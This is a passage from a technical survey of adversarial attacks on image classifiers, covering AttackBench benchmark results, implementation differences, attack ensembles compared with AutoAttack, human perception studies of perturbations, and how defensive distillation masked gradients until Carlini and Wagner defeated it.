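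AttackBench covers 102 attack implementations, because different programmers have written their own versions of most attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against five models: one undefended, three with different defences, and one whose defence obscures its gradients. They ran a smaller selection on 5,000 ImageNet photographs against four models. All the attacks were untargeted, and nearly all used their default settings.

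AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It counts the passes without changing the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, it receives only correct labels and zero gradients, so it can continue running but makes no further progress. AttackBench then keeps the best adversarial image from the whole run.

Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD do not look for the smallest perturbation, so AttackBench runs them several times with different perturbation budgets. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap between them. With ten trials, PGD has about 100 steps for each.

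The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Optimality and the number of passes are averages over the five models. Each batch had 128 images, and the times are probably for one batch on the slowest model.

| Attack | Size measure | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 62.9% | 40 | 20 | 8 s |
| DeepFool | L-infinity | 46.8% | 129 | 128 | 64 s |
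| PGD | L-infinity | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 | 282 s |
| Auto-PGD | L-infinity | 97.5% | 775 | 755 | 712 s |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% | 256 | 255 | 21 s |
| FMN | L2 | 90.8% | 998 | 998 | 275 s |
| DDN | L2 | 92.9% | 998 | 998 | 278 s |
| Auto-PGD | L2 | 92.9% | 775 | 755 | 709 s |
| FMN | L0 | 85.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 279 s |
| σ-zero | L0 | 98.4% | 999 | 999 | 292 s |

The scores are comparable only within one size measure, because each measure has its own best curve.

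The fast attacks find adversarial images but do little to shrink the perturbations. FGSM takes one step in a fixed direction, and most of its 60 passes here went into trying different budgets. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. On the undefended network, it scored 67.0% in L-infinity, compared with 56.2% for FGSM. On the model that obscures its gradients, it scored only 0.9%, compared with 51.8% for FGSM. DeepFool still fooled that model on 92% of images without a perturbation budget, so that success rate does not show how large its perturbations were.

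VFGA, the fastest of the better L0 attacks, is also less reliable. On CIFAR-10 it used about 400 passes and succeeded on 80.2% of images, but on ImageNet it succeeded on only 63.6%.

Among the slower attacks, a longer running time does not always improve results much. DDN and Auto-PGD have the same overall L2 score, although Auto-PGD took more than twice as long. Their strengths differ by model. In L2, DDN scored 98% on the undefended network, about the same as Auto-PGD, but on the model with obscured gradients DDN scored 83% and the best version of Auto-PGD scored 96%. No attack reached 100% on average in any measure, which supports running several and keeping the best result for each image.

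The 2,000-pass limit puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage because its full search can take tens of thousands of gradient computations. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the search to fit the limit. A common version of the L2 attack averaged about 82% over the five CIFAR-10 models, though it scored 96% on the undefended network.

AttackBench lists JSMA as an L0 attack available in one library but reports no results for it, and none of the six L0 implementations tested on CIFAR-10 is a version of it. JSMA may have been left out because the benchmark covers only untargeted attacks and the original JSMA needs a target. The limit of 2,000 passes would not have excluded it on CIFAR-10, where each round takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, one per class, so about 180 rounds would fit. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only one round would fit.

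Nearly all the best attacks ignore the length of the gradient and set the size of each step separately, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), again finds that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD are consistently the best. The AttackBench team includes inventors of σ-zero, DDN and FMN. The choice of limit and default settings may favor attacks that the team designed for about 1,000 steps, though this doesn't invalidate the ranking.

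### How much the code matters

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up the allowed passes before the attack has tried smaller budgets. Without that limit, they could make the attack stronger, so the low score reflects a setting poorly suited to the test, not necessarily an error.

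The original code can also do badly. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L-infinity, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in AdvLib, another library. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss, but this difference seems too small to explain a gap of almost 60 points, since the original code scored 97.5% in L-infinity on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy.

An attack's code also affects its speed. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD took 264 seconds and the original took 712, although they used nearly the same number of passes. They scored 97.9% and 99.0% respectively. Part of the reason for the difference in speed may be that only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own budget. Counting passes is therefore fairer than timing when comparing methods, although it leaves out work done outside the model, such as JSMA's scoring of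 pixel pairs.

Some implementations crashed, including the original Brendel-Bethge code, which stops with an error if any of its starting images has the right label. The TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass on batches of CIFAR-10 images and then did nothing, although it scored 98.5% in L-infinity when it received one image at a time. In the detailed results, the failed run on the undefended network had a success rate of 5.2%, probably just the images that the network already mislabelled, and an optimality of 66%, which by definition should be close to zero. Scores for attacks that mostly failed are therefore unreliable, but every attack in the table above succeeded on at least 97% of images.

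Faulty attack code has also distorted conclusions about defences. DeepSec tested 16 attacks, including JSMA, on 13 defended models. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, called its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading", partly because incorrect implementations made the attacks look much weaker than they were. He ran DeepSec's JSMA and got a 72.3% success rate, close to the 76% in the DeepSec paper, but the CleverHans version reached 95% on the same network. The two programs also produced clearly different pictures from an all-black image, even though DeepSec's code derives from CleverHans.

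Carlini's other objections would apply even if the code were correct. DeepSec tested defences with adversarial images made for undefended models, so it measured transfer rather than what an attacker could do with the defended model's own gradients. It also averaged each defence's results over all the attacks. If three attacks leave robust accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10%, the average is 60%, but an attacker would use the third attack and leave 10%.

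Testing an attack on an undefended model with known results is a sensible check before using it on a new model. If the attack does much worse than expected, the problem is probably in the code or the settings.

### Recombining the parts of known attacks

AttackBench compares attacks as complete programs, so it cannot easily show which part of an attack makes it strong. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts and tried every combination. The parts fall into six groups:

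- Loss: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit.
- Saliency map: JSMA's, one based on DeepFool's distance formula, or none.
- Size measure: L0, L2 or L-infinity.
- Random start: with or without.
- Change of variables: with or without the tanh formula that keeps pixels valid.
- Optimiser: plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's steps with momentum, or FAB's steps back towards the original.

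This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. JSMA, for example, is represented by a combination of the correct class's logit, JSMA's saliency map, the L0 measure and plain gradient steps. This saliency map differs from the original because it has no target class and uses the same formula for brightening and darkening. The L0 step also changes one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The results therefore apply to a variant of JSMA and are weak evidence of how well the original can reach a chosen label.

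On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget each attack needed to reduce a network's accuracy below 1%. They scaled the budgets to range from 0 to 1.

| Size measure | Best recombined attack | Best known attack | Other known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.10 | JSMA, 0.17 | none tested |
| L2 | 0.12 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.24 | DeepFool and FAB never got below 1% |
| L-infinity | 0.22 | Auto-PGD with DLR, 0.24 | basic iterative method, 0.28; PGD, 0.29 |

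If the L0 figures are shares of the 784 pixels, JSMA had to change about 133 pixels and the best new attack about 78. JSMA ranked about thirtieth among the 192 L0 attacks. Most of these attacks never reduced accuracy below 1%, often because a random start changes nearly every pixel and immediately uses up the L0 budget.

The measure also understates how effective DeepFool and FAB were. Both reduced accuracy steeply with tiny perturbations but failed on a few remaining images, so they counted as needing an infinite budget. The whole curve is therefore more informative than the point where it reaches a chosen accuracy.

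JSMA's saliency map seemed to make the attack less effective in this test, because replacing it with DeepFool's map, or using no map, almost always helped. But when Sheatsley and colleagues compared whole curves, they said JSMA's map was likely to do better than DeepFool's against MNIST with an L0 budget. Both results may be right, since the tests measure different things, but the value of JSMA's heuristic remains unsettled.

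The whole-curve comparison used 1,690 statistical tests to compare choices of attack components across seven datasets. Only three of the datasets contain images; the others describe phishing websites, network traffic and malware. The tanh change of variables did worse than the alternative in all 86 significant comparisons that involved it. Adam won about half of the significant comparisons between optimisers, more than any other optimiser.

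The best combination depended heavily on the setting. Rankings of attacks on CIFAR-10 differed greatly from those on the other datasets, and rankings for L0 did not carry over to L-infinity. Defences also changed the rankings. The ten best attacks on an undefended MNIST network, with perturbation size measured in L2, had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a network trained to resist attack. An attack's success on an undefended digit classifier is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one for testing a defence.

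Sheatsley and colleagues also added computing time to the budget:

total cost = size of the perturbation + θ × time

When θ = 0, attacks are compared only by perturbation size, as in most papers. A larger θ gives running time more weight, so a slow attack needs a much smaller perturbation to compensate. This puts JSMA and DeepFool at a disadvantage because they need a slope for every input and every class. Including time changed the ranking considerably in L0 but made little difference in L-infinity.

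### Combining attacks within a fixed number of queries

Because no single attack is best everywhere, *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) examined how to divide a limited number of queries among several. It covered 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The researchers chose the combinations of attacks using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

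The candidates were seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of Auto-PGD developed for the study. Each could use up to 1,000 queries per run, counting forward and backward passes. Most could restart from random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong labels. The selection procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the change that raises average optimality most per added query. If 200 more queries for one attack would add 0.4 points and 500 more for another would add 0.5, it chooses the first, which gains 0.002 points per query rather than 0.001.

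The procedure produced combinations with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. In the largest L0 combination, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries, most of them for random restarts and for targeting separate wrong labels. A strong attack adds little to a combination if the other attacks already find equally small perturbations. The L2 combination, for example, left out DDN, even though DDN had ranked first for L2 in AttackBench.

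The next table shows on how many of the 13 test models each 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Size measure | Whole curve | Standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

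The combination improves on AutoAttack in L2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, while the combination reduced it to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-query version did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard L2 budget. In L-infinity, the most common measure, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard budget, where the combination matched it on four models and beat it on one.

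The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the new method. The researchers measured the combinations against a best curve built from the same pool of attacks, which did not include AutoAttack. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets, because it tests only one budget at a time.

At the standard budgets, AutoAttack averaged fewer than 200 queries per image on the weakest models and more than 7,500 on the most resistant, because it runs each of its attacks only on images where the earlier ones failed. The 12,000-query combination therefore used more queries than AutoAttack on every model at a single budget. However, one run of the combination gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack has to start again for each new budget.

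The curves also show that rankings of defences depend on ε. For instance, at an L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 defence keeps 70.3% of images correctly labelled and another only 58.9%, but the second does better at larger budgets. When the researchers ranked the models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. In L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

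*Adversarial Frontiers* therefore ranks defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical defence that does as well on each image as the model most resistant on that image. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the ranking still depends on how perturbation size is measured. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first in L-infinity was 16th of 20 in L2 and 14th in L1. The area also includes large perturbation budgets that may not matter in practice, so readers interested in small perturbations still need to look at that part of the curve.

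A test with few queries can rule out a weak defence, because more queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new one cannot reverse the result. However, the method is only as good as the attacks in its pool. They all use gradients, so they can overestimate the robustness of a defence that obscures its gradients. AutoAttack reduces this risk by including Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

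### The methods side by side

The costs in this table come from different experiments and give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Size measure | Cost per image | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 2 passes | Quick checks and large batches of adversarial images |
| PGD | Usually L-infinity or L2 | 2 passes per step, often 40 to 1,000 steps, multiplied by the number of starts | Testing at a fixed budget; adversarial training |
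| Auto-PGD | L1, L2, L-infinity | 2 passes per step, often 100 steps | Testing at a fixed budget without choosing a step size |
| AutoAttack | L1, L2, L-infinity | About 200 to 7,600 passes on average, depending on the model | Standard minimum test for a new defence |
| L-BFGS | L2 | A full optimisation for each penalty weight | Mainly of historical interest |
| DeepFool | L2, L-infinity | A few steps, each with a gradient for every class considered | Fast estimate of distance on undefended models |
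| Carlini-Wagner | L0, L2, L-infinity | Thousands to tens of thousands of gradients | Small perturbations that produce a chosen label |
| DDN | L2 | 200 to 2,000 passes | Fast search for the smallest L2 change |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | About 2,000 passes | Robustness curves in any of the four measures |
| JSMA | L0 | One backward pass per class in each round, plus scoring all pairs | Reaching a chosen label with few changes on small inputs |
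| σ-zero | L0 | About 2,000 passes | Fewest changed values when any wrong label will do |
| Substitute model | Depends on the attack used | About 800 to 10,000 labels in total for digits, then a white-box attack on the substitute | Models whose gradients are unavailable |

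## Whether people can see the changes

Researchers comparing attacks measure how small a perturbation is and usually assume that it does not mislead people. Papers often call such changes "imperceptible", a word that conflates three claims: that people cannot detect the alteration, that they still name the object correctly whether or not they notice anything odd, and that the change does not affect their judgement at all. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A digit covered in white specks is obviously altered but may still be easy to recognise as a 7, and a change that nobody notices could still affect a close decision.

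The changes in an adversarial image can be visible, as long as the object stays recognisable. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the belief that the changes must be imperceptible as a common misunderstanding of the definition.

### Reading altered digits

Papernot and colleagues tested digit recognition with 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed each participant three digit images, either originals or versions altered by JSMA, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

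| Digits shown | Participants | Images | Identified as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 222 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels turned white | 184 (with the next row) | 1,707 (with the next row) | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% turned white | | | no figure | 71% |
| Pixels brightened or darkened by varying amounts | 203 | 5,355 | 96% | 95% |

People could still read most of the altered digits, although they made about twice as many mistakes as with the originals. Recognition fell to 71% once the attack had changed more than 14.29% of the pixels, but the average successful attack changes far fewer. The study put all digits above 14.29% into one group, so it does not show where between light and heavy distortion the drop begins. People read the digits about as well as the originals when the strength of each change was 0.7 or less in either direction,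 and they named about 90% correctly at full strength.

Some of the counts do not add up. The three groups total 461 people, not 349, and 203 people who saw three digits each would have seen 609 digits, not 5,355. Some participants probably took part several times. Papernot and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

Neither question asked whether the digit looked altered. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless write that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", citing the finding that people still classify the digits correctly. But people can classify a digit correctly and still notice the changes, many of which are probably easy to see. A typical successful attack turns about 32 pixels fully white in an image only 28 pixels wide. Papernot and colleagues thought that darkened pixels were harder to spot, but did not test this either.

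### Spotting faint changes in photographs

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 produces a faint change spread over the whole photograph. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested but detected changes of 4/255 and 8/255 with some consistency. Participants in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did no better than guessing when trying to detect changes of 4/255 in photographs of faces. The two studies used different images and attacks, so there is no reason to expect a single threshold.

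*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people sorted 50 pictures, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These figures are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flagged 27% of all pictures at random would also flag about 27% of the altered ones. At 8/255 the participants also misjudged more of the clean pictures than at 16/255, which suggests they were closer to guessing.

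In another test from the same paper, researchers showed ten people 40 pictures, all altered by one of four attacks with a budget of 16/255, and told them to pick exactly 20 as altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. These results show that some attacks are much more conspicuous than others at the same budget. They don't show how often people would notice the changes unprompted, because the average had to be 50% however visible the changes were.

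People were better at spotting changes in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), where eight participants saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean pictures original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two attacks that alter pixels directly. For DiffAttack, which fooled other models less often, the figure was 57%. With so few participants, this is only a rough indication, as the paper acknowledges.

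Some attacks drop the usual limits on the size of the changes and aim for a natural-looking image instead. Their inventors have claimed that people cannot see the changes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such claims, collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people easily told the altered images from authentic ones.

### Why equal sizes look unequal

The usual size measures ignore where the changes are and what surrounds them. Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale night photograph has a black sky. Brightening every pixel by 0.02, about five levels out of 255, gives an L2 size of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2, and few people would notice without the original beside it. Turning four neighbouring sky pixels white also gives √(4 × 1²) = 2, but it puts a bright spot on a black background.

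The position of the changed pixels can also affect what the picture shows. Twenty pixels changed from black to white look like specks if they are scattered around a 3, but they turn it into an 8 if they close the two gaps on its left. The L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original image are the same in both cases.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this with 399 people. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial images not designed to mislead people, and another saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead both people and the network. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. The study used attack-resistant networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

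| Measure and images | Size of the change | Unaltered | Adversarial | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People read the adversarial digits made by JSMA as well as the originals, which independently supports Papernot and colleagues' finding about recognition. The last column is for digits that a team member edited by hand in a photo program while checking the network's response. These had slightly fewer changed pixels than the JSMA digits, but almost nobody gave them their original label.

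For the L2 test, Sharif and colleagues made two altered versions of each photograph, both at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the original. They searched for one version starting from an image with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, and for the other starting from an image with low SSIM. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Recognition was 32 percentage points lower for the second version, despite the equal L2 distance.

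These changes are much larger than those in most tests of classifiers. An L2 distance of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is twelve times the common budget of 0.5, and equals a root-mean-square change of about 28 brightness levels per value. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. At that limit, recognition fell from 91% to 79% even for images that were not meant to mislead people. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits. Their results show that a size limit alone does not ensure that people can still recognize an image, but do not establish how often the usual limits fail.

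The measures can also give large distances for images that look similar to people. Sharif and colleagues describe two slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 pictures that still look much like the originals. Both would exceed any ordinary perturbation budget, because at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 19.9 apart in L1. The comparison left out 1s, many of which look like 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L1 distance almost four times as large, yet the digit stays easy to read. L-infinity handles this case better, because the 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 at some pixel, compared with 0.1 for the uniform change. Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

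SSIM is not a reliable replacement. In one of Sharif and colleagues' examples, two pictures of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum, while one of them and a noisy copy of it score only 0.77. A picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy of it score 0.36. Newer measures compare images using the internal features of a neural network. Shirian and colleagues used two of these, LPIPS and DISTS, and found that capping the change to each value made some L1 perturbations on ImageNet less distorting by those measures. They do not claim that people would find the capped perturbations harder to see. Sharif and colleagues recommend testing with people until better measures exist.

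### When perturbations made for machines sway people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images that fool networks also fool people. To make this more likely, they attacked ten ImageNet networks at once. In front of each network they placed a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers chose a perturbation size of 32/255 so that the changes would be noticeable.

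Any strong perturbation could cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so as a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. The size and texture stayed the same, but the perturbation no longer lined up with the object, and two test networks changed their label on fewer than 1.5% of these pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to report the same experiment, found that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

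In another test, both of the answers offered to participants were wrong. They might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders or snakes), people chose the label the picture had been perturbed towards more than half the time. Poor image quality alone would not push them towards one particular wrong label.

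Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would usually still name the object correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 participants and pictures of cats and dogs. Without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Most answers were correct, but some of the original effect may have come from perturbations that covered informative parts of the picture.

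The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, again with Papernot among the authors, used smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels out of 255 and let people look as long as they liked. Participants saw two nearly identical copies of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three versions:

- One copy of a cat picture was more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. People agreed with the networks 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. A perturbation that merely sharpened or blurred the cat could have the same effect.
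- One copy of a picture of something else had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points. The unflipped copies looked more distorted, but a separate control suggested that people were not choosing on that basis.
- One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People answered the question for each class, and the bias was again 5 to 7 points. A general preference for the sharper or more distorted copy cannot explain this, because the choice depended on the question.

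The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all perturbation sizes. Even at a perturbation size of two brightness levels, the bias was statistically reliable but small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2 in each version. In the cat-and-truck version, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time at this size, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the images.

The design makes such a weak effect measurable because the object gives people no reason to prefer either copy. When people named the object in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 levels. Perturbations of this size can therefore influence a judgement with almost no effect on recognition.

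In another experiment, people tended to find perturbations from a vision transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the picture's edges more closely, and this visible structure may partly explain the result.

Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can reliably guess the label a machine gave to an adversarial image, for images including television-like static, altered digits and photographs. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines is weak and falls to near chance with better controls. They attribute much of it to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few labels offered. This objection is weaker for the paired pictures of Veerabadran and colleagues,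 because both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph and have nearly the same colours.

### Images made with robust models

A model trained to resist attack may be fooled only by changes that make the picture look more like another class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports signs of this in attacks on a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions of an image. Perturbations within 8/255 that fooled the model "not infrequently" changed what people saw in similar ways. If people also see the new class, the image is not adversarial, but standard tests would still count the attack as a success. The note does not present this as a controlled experiment, so how often it happens remains uncertain.

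A model that resists small perturbations does not necessarily sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find 1,008 images, each of which two robust ImageNet models confidently labeled differently. They did not perturb photographs, so the results do not show whether people can see small changes. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels for the images. Each of the four models used to make the images predicted 48.6% to 51.3% of individual choices, while the majority vote of other participants predicted 85.0% to 86.8%.

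The four models' average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two competing models. A model with human-like categories should have done clearly better than the rest, but none of the four did. Another comparison, in which the average was not fixed, used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

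## Where the attacks stop working

An attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the allowed perturbation, or because the search missed one. Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel as input, with a value of 0.50, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.10. If the label changes only at 0.70, no permitted change can work. If the label changes at 0.55 but the output is flat on both sides of that point, changing the pixel to 0.56 would fool the classifier, but a gradient attack gets a slope of zero and never changes the pixel. The attack's success rate is 0% in both cases.

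### Defensive distillation

A defence called defensive distillation made networks almost perfectly flat in this way, and for some months it looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tested it against JSMA, the attack that much the same group had just invented. The defence relies on a version of softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T:

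pⱼ = exp(Zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ / T)

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1. With logits of 10, 5 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 20, the same logits give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so the label stays the same.

The defender then trains two networks of the same design:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
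2. Run every training image through it and record the probabilities.
3. Train the second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as its labels.
4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

Engineers had already used distillation to pass on what a large network had learned to a smaller one, by training the smaller network on the larger one's output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues wanted to use these probabilities to make a network harder to attack. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and a network trained on these numbers can stay uncertain about an ambiguous digit. They expected its output to vary more smoothly around the training images, which would leave the attacker with smaller slopes. The defence requires one extra training run and doesn't slow the finished network down.

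JSMA was run on 100 test images for each network, once for each of the nine wrong labels, changing at most 112 values per attempt. The table gives its success rate over the 900 attempts on each network.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

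At a temperature of 100, only about four of the 900 attempts on digits succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary images changed little. At a temperature of 20, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Distillation also shrank the slopes. The average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

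### Why the slopes vanished

The derivative of the tempered softmax shows what went wrong with this reading. The slope of one class's probability with respect to pixel i is

∂pⱼ / ∂xᵢ = (pⱼ / T) × Σₖ pₖ (∂Zⱼ / ∂xᵢ − ∂Zₖ / ∂xᵢ)

Papernot and colleagues noted that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes every slope smaller. They supposed that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

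However, the network learns during training to make its logits about T times larger, because softmax now divides them by T and the loss still rewards confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100.

Suppose the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 during training and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The largest logit then leads the others by about 6.8 after the division by 100, and so by about 680 before it. After training, the network no longer divides the logits, so the full lead of 680 applies, far above the roughly 110 at which rounding makes the attacker's gradient zero.

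Lowering the distilled network's temperature from 100 to 1 doesn't change any of its labels, so its adversarial images stay the same. The lower temperature only makes the gradients hard for attacks to use. Any real resistance would have to come from training on the recorded probabilities.

The vanishing slopes stop L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues had tested against distillation. JSMA with logits also fails, although its slopes do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the way it counts every class equally, a problem they say larger logits make worse. Larger logits alone can't explain the failure, because multiplying all the logits by 100 would also multiply all of JSMA's slopes by 100, and the attack would pick the same pixels. The logits of a distilled network must also differ in their proportions. FGSM continues to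 fail even after the attacker divides the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

### How the attack came back

Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the first repair, a small one, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They kept JSMA's greedy search but divided the logits by T before applying softmax, and took the slopes of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. Because probabilities add up to 1, the new score is twice the slope of the target's probability, so the attack changes the pixel that raises this probability fastest.

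Against a digit classifier distilled at a temperature of 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen label in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that they tuned their modifications to the attack for the distilled network, so the comparison may not mean that distillation makes a network easier to fool.

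Their three later attacks, which search for the smallest change, avoid the problem by using differences between logits. The attacks reached every target on the distilled networks. The next table shows how much they had to change an image to reach a random target.

| Size measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
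| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". This is fair for the digits and for the number of changed pixels, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%. The defence may have had some effect there, though the L-infinity distance was still only 0.023, or about six brightness levels out of 255.

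Members of the original team later revised the method. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the revision as a fix for numerical instabilities, while *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes it as an attempt to get around gradient masking. The team still saw one advantage in distillation, namely that the defender doesn't have to make adversarial images.

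### Gradient masking and tests that fit the defence

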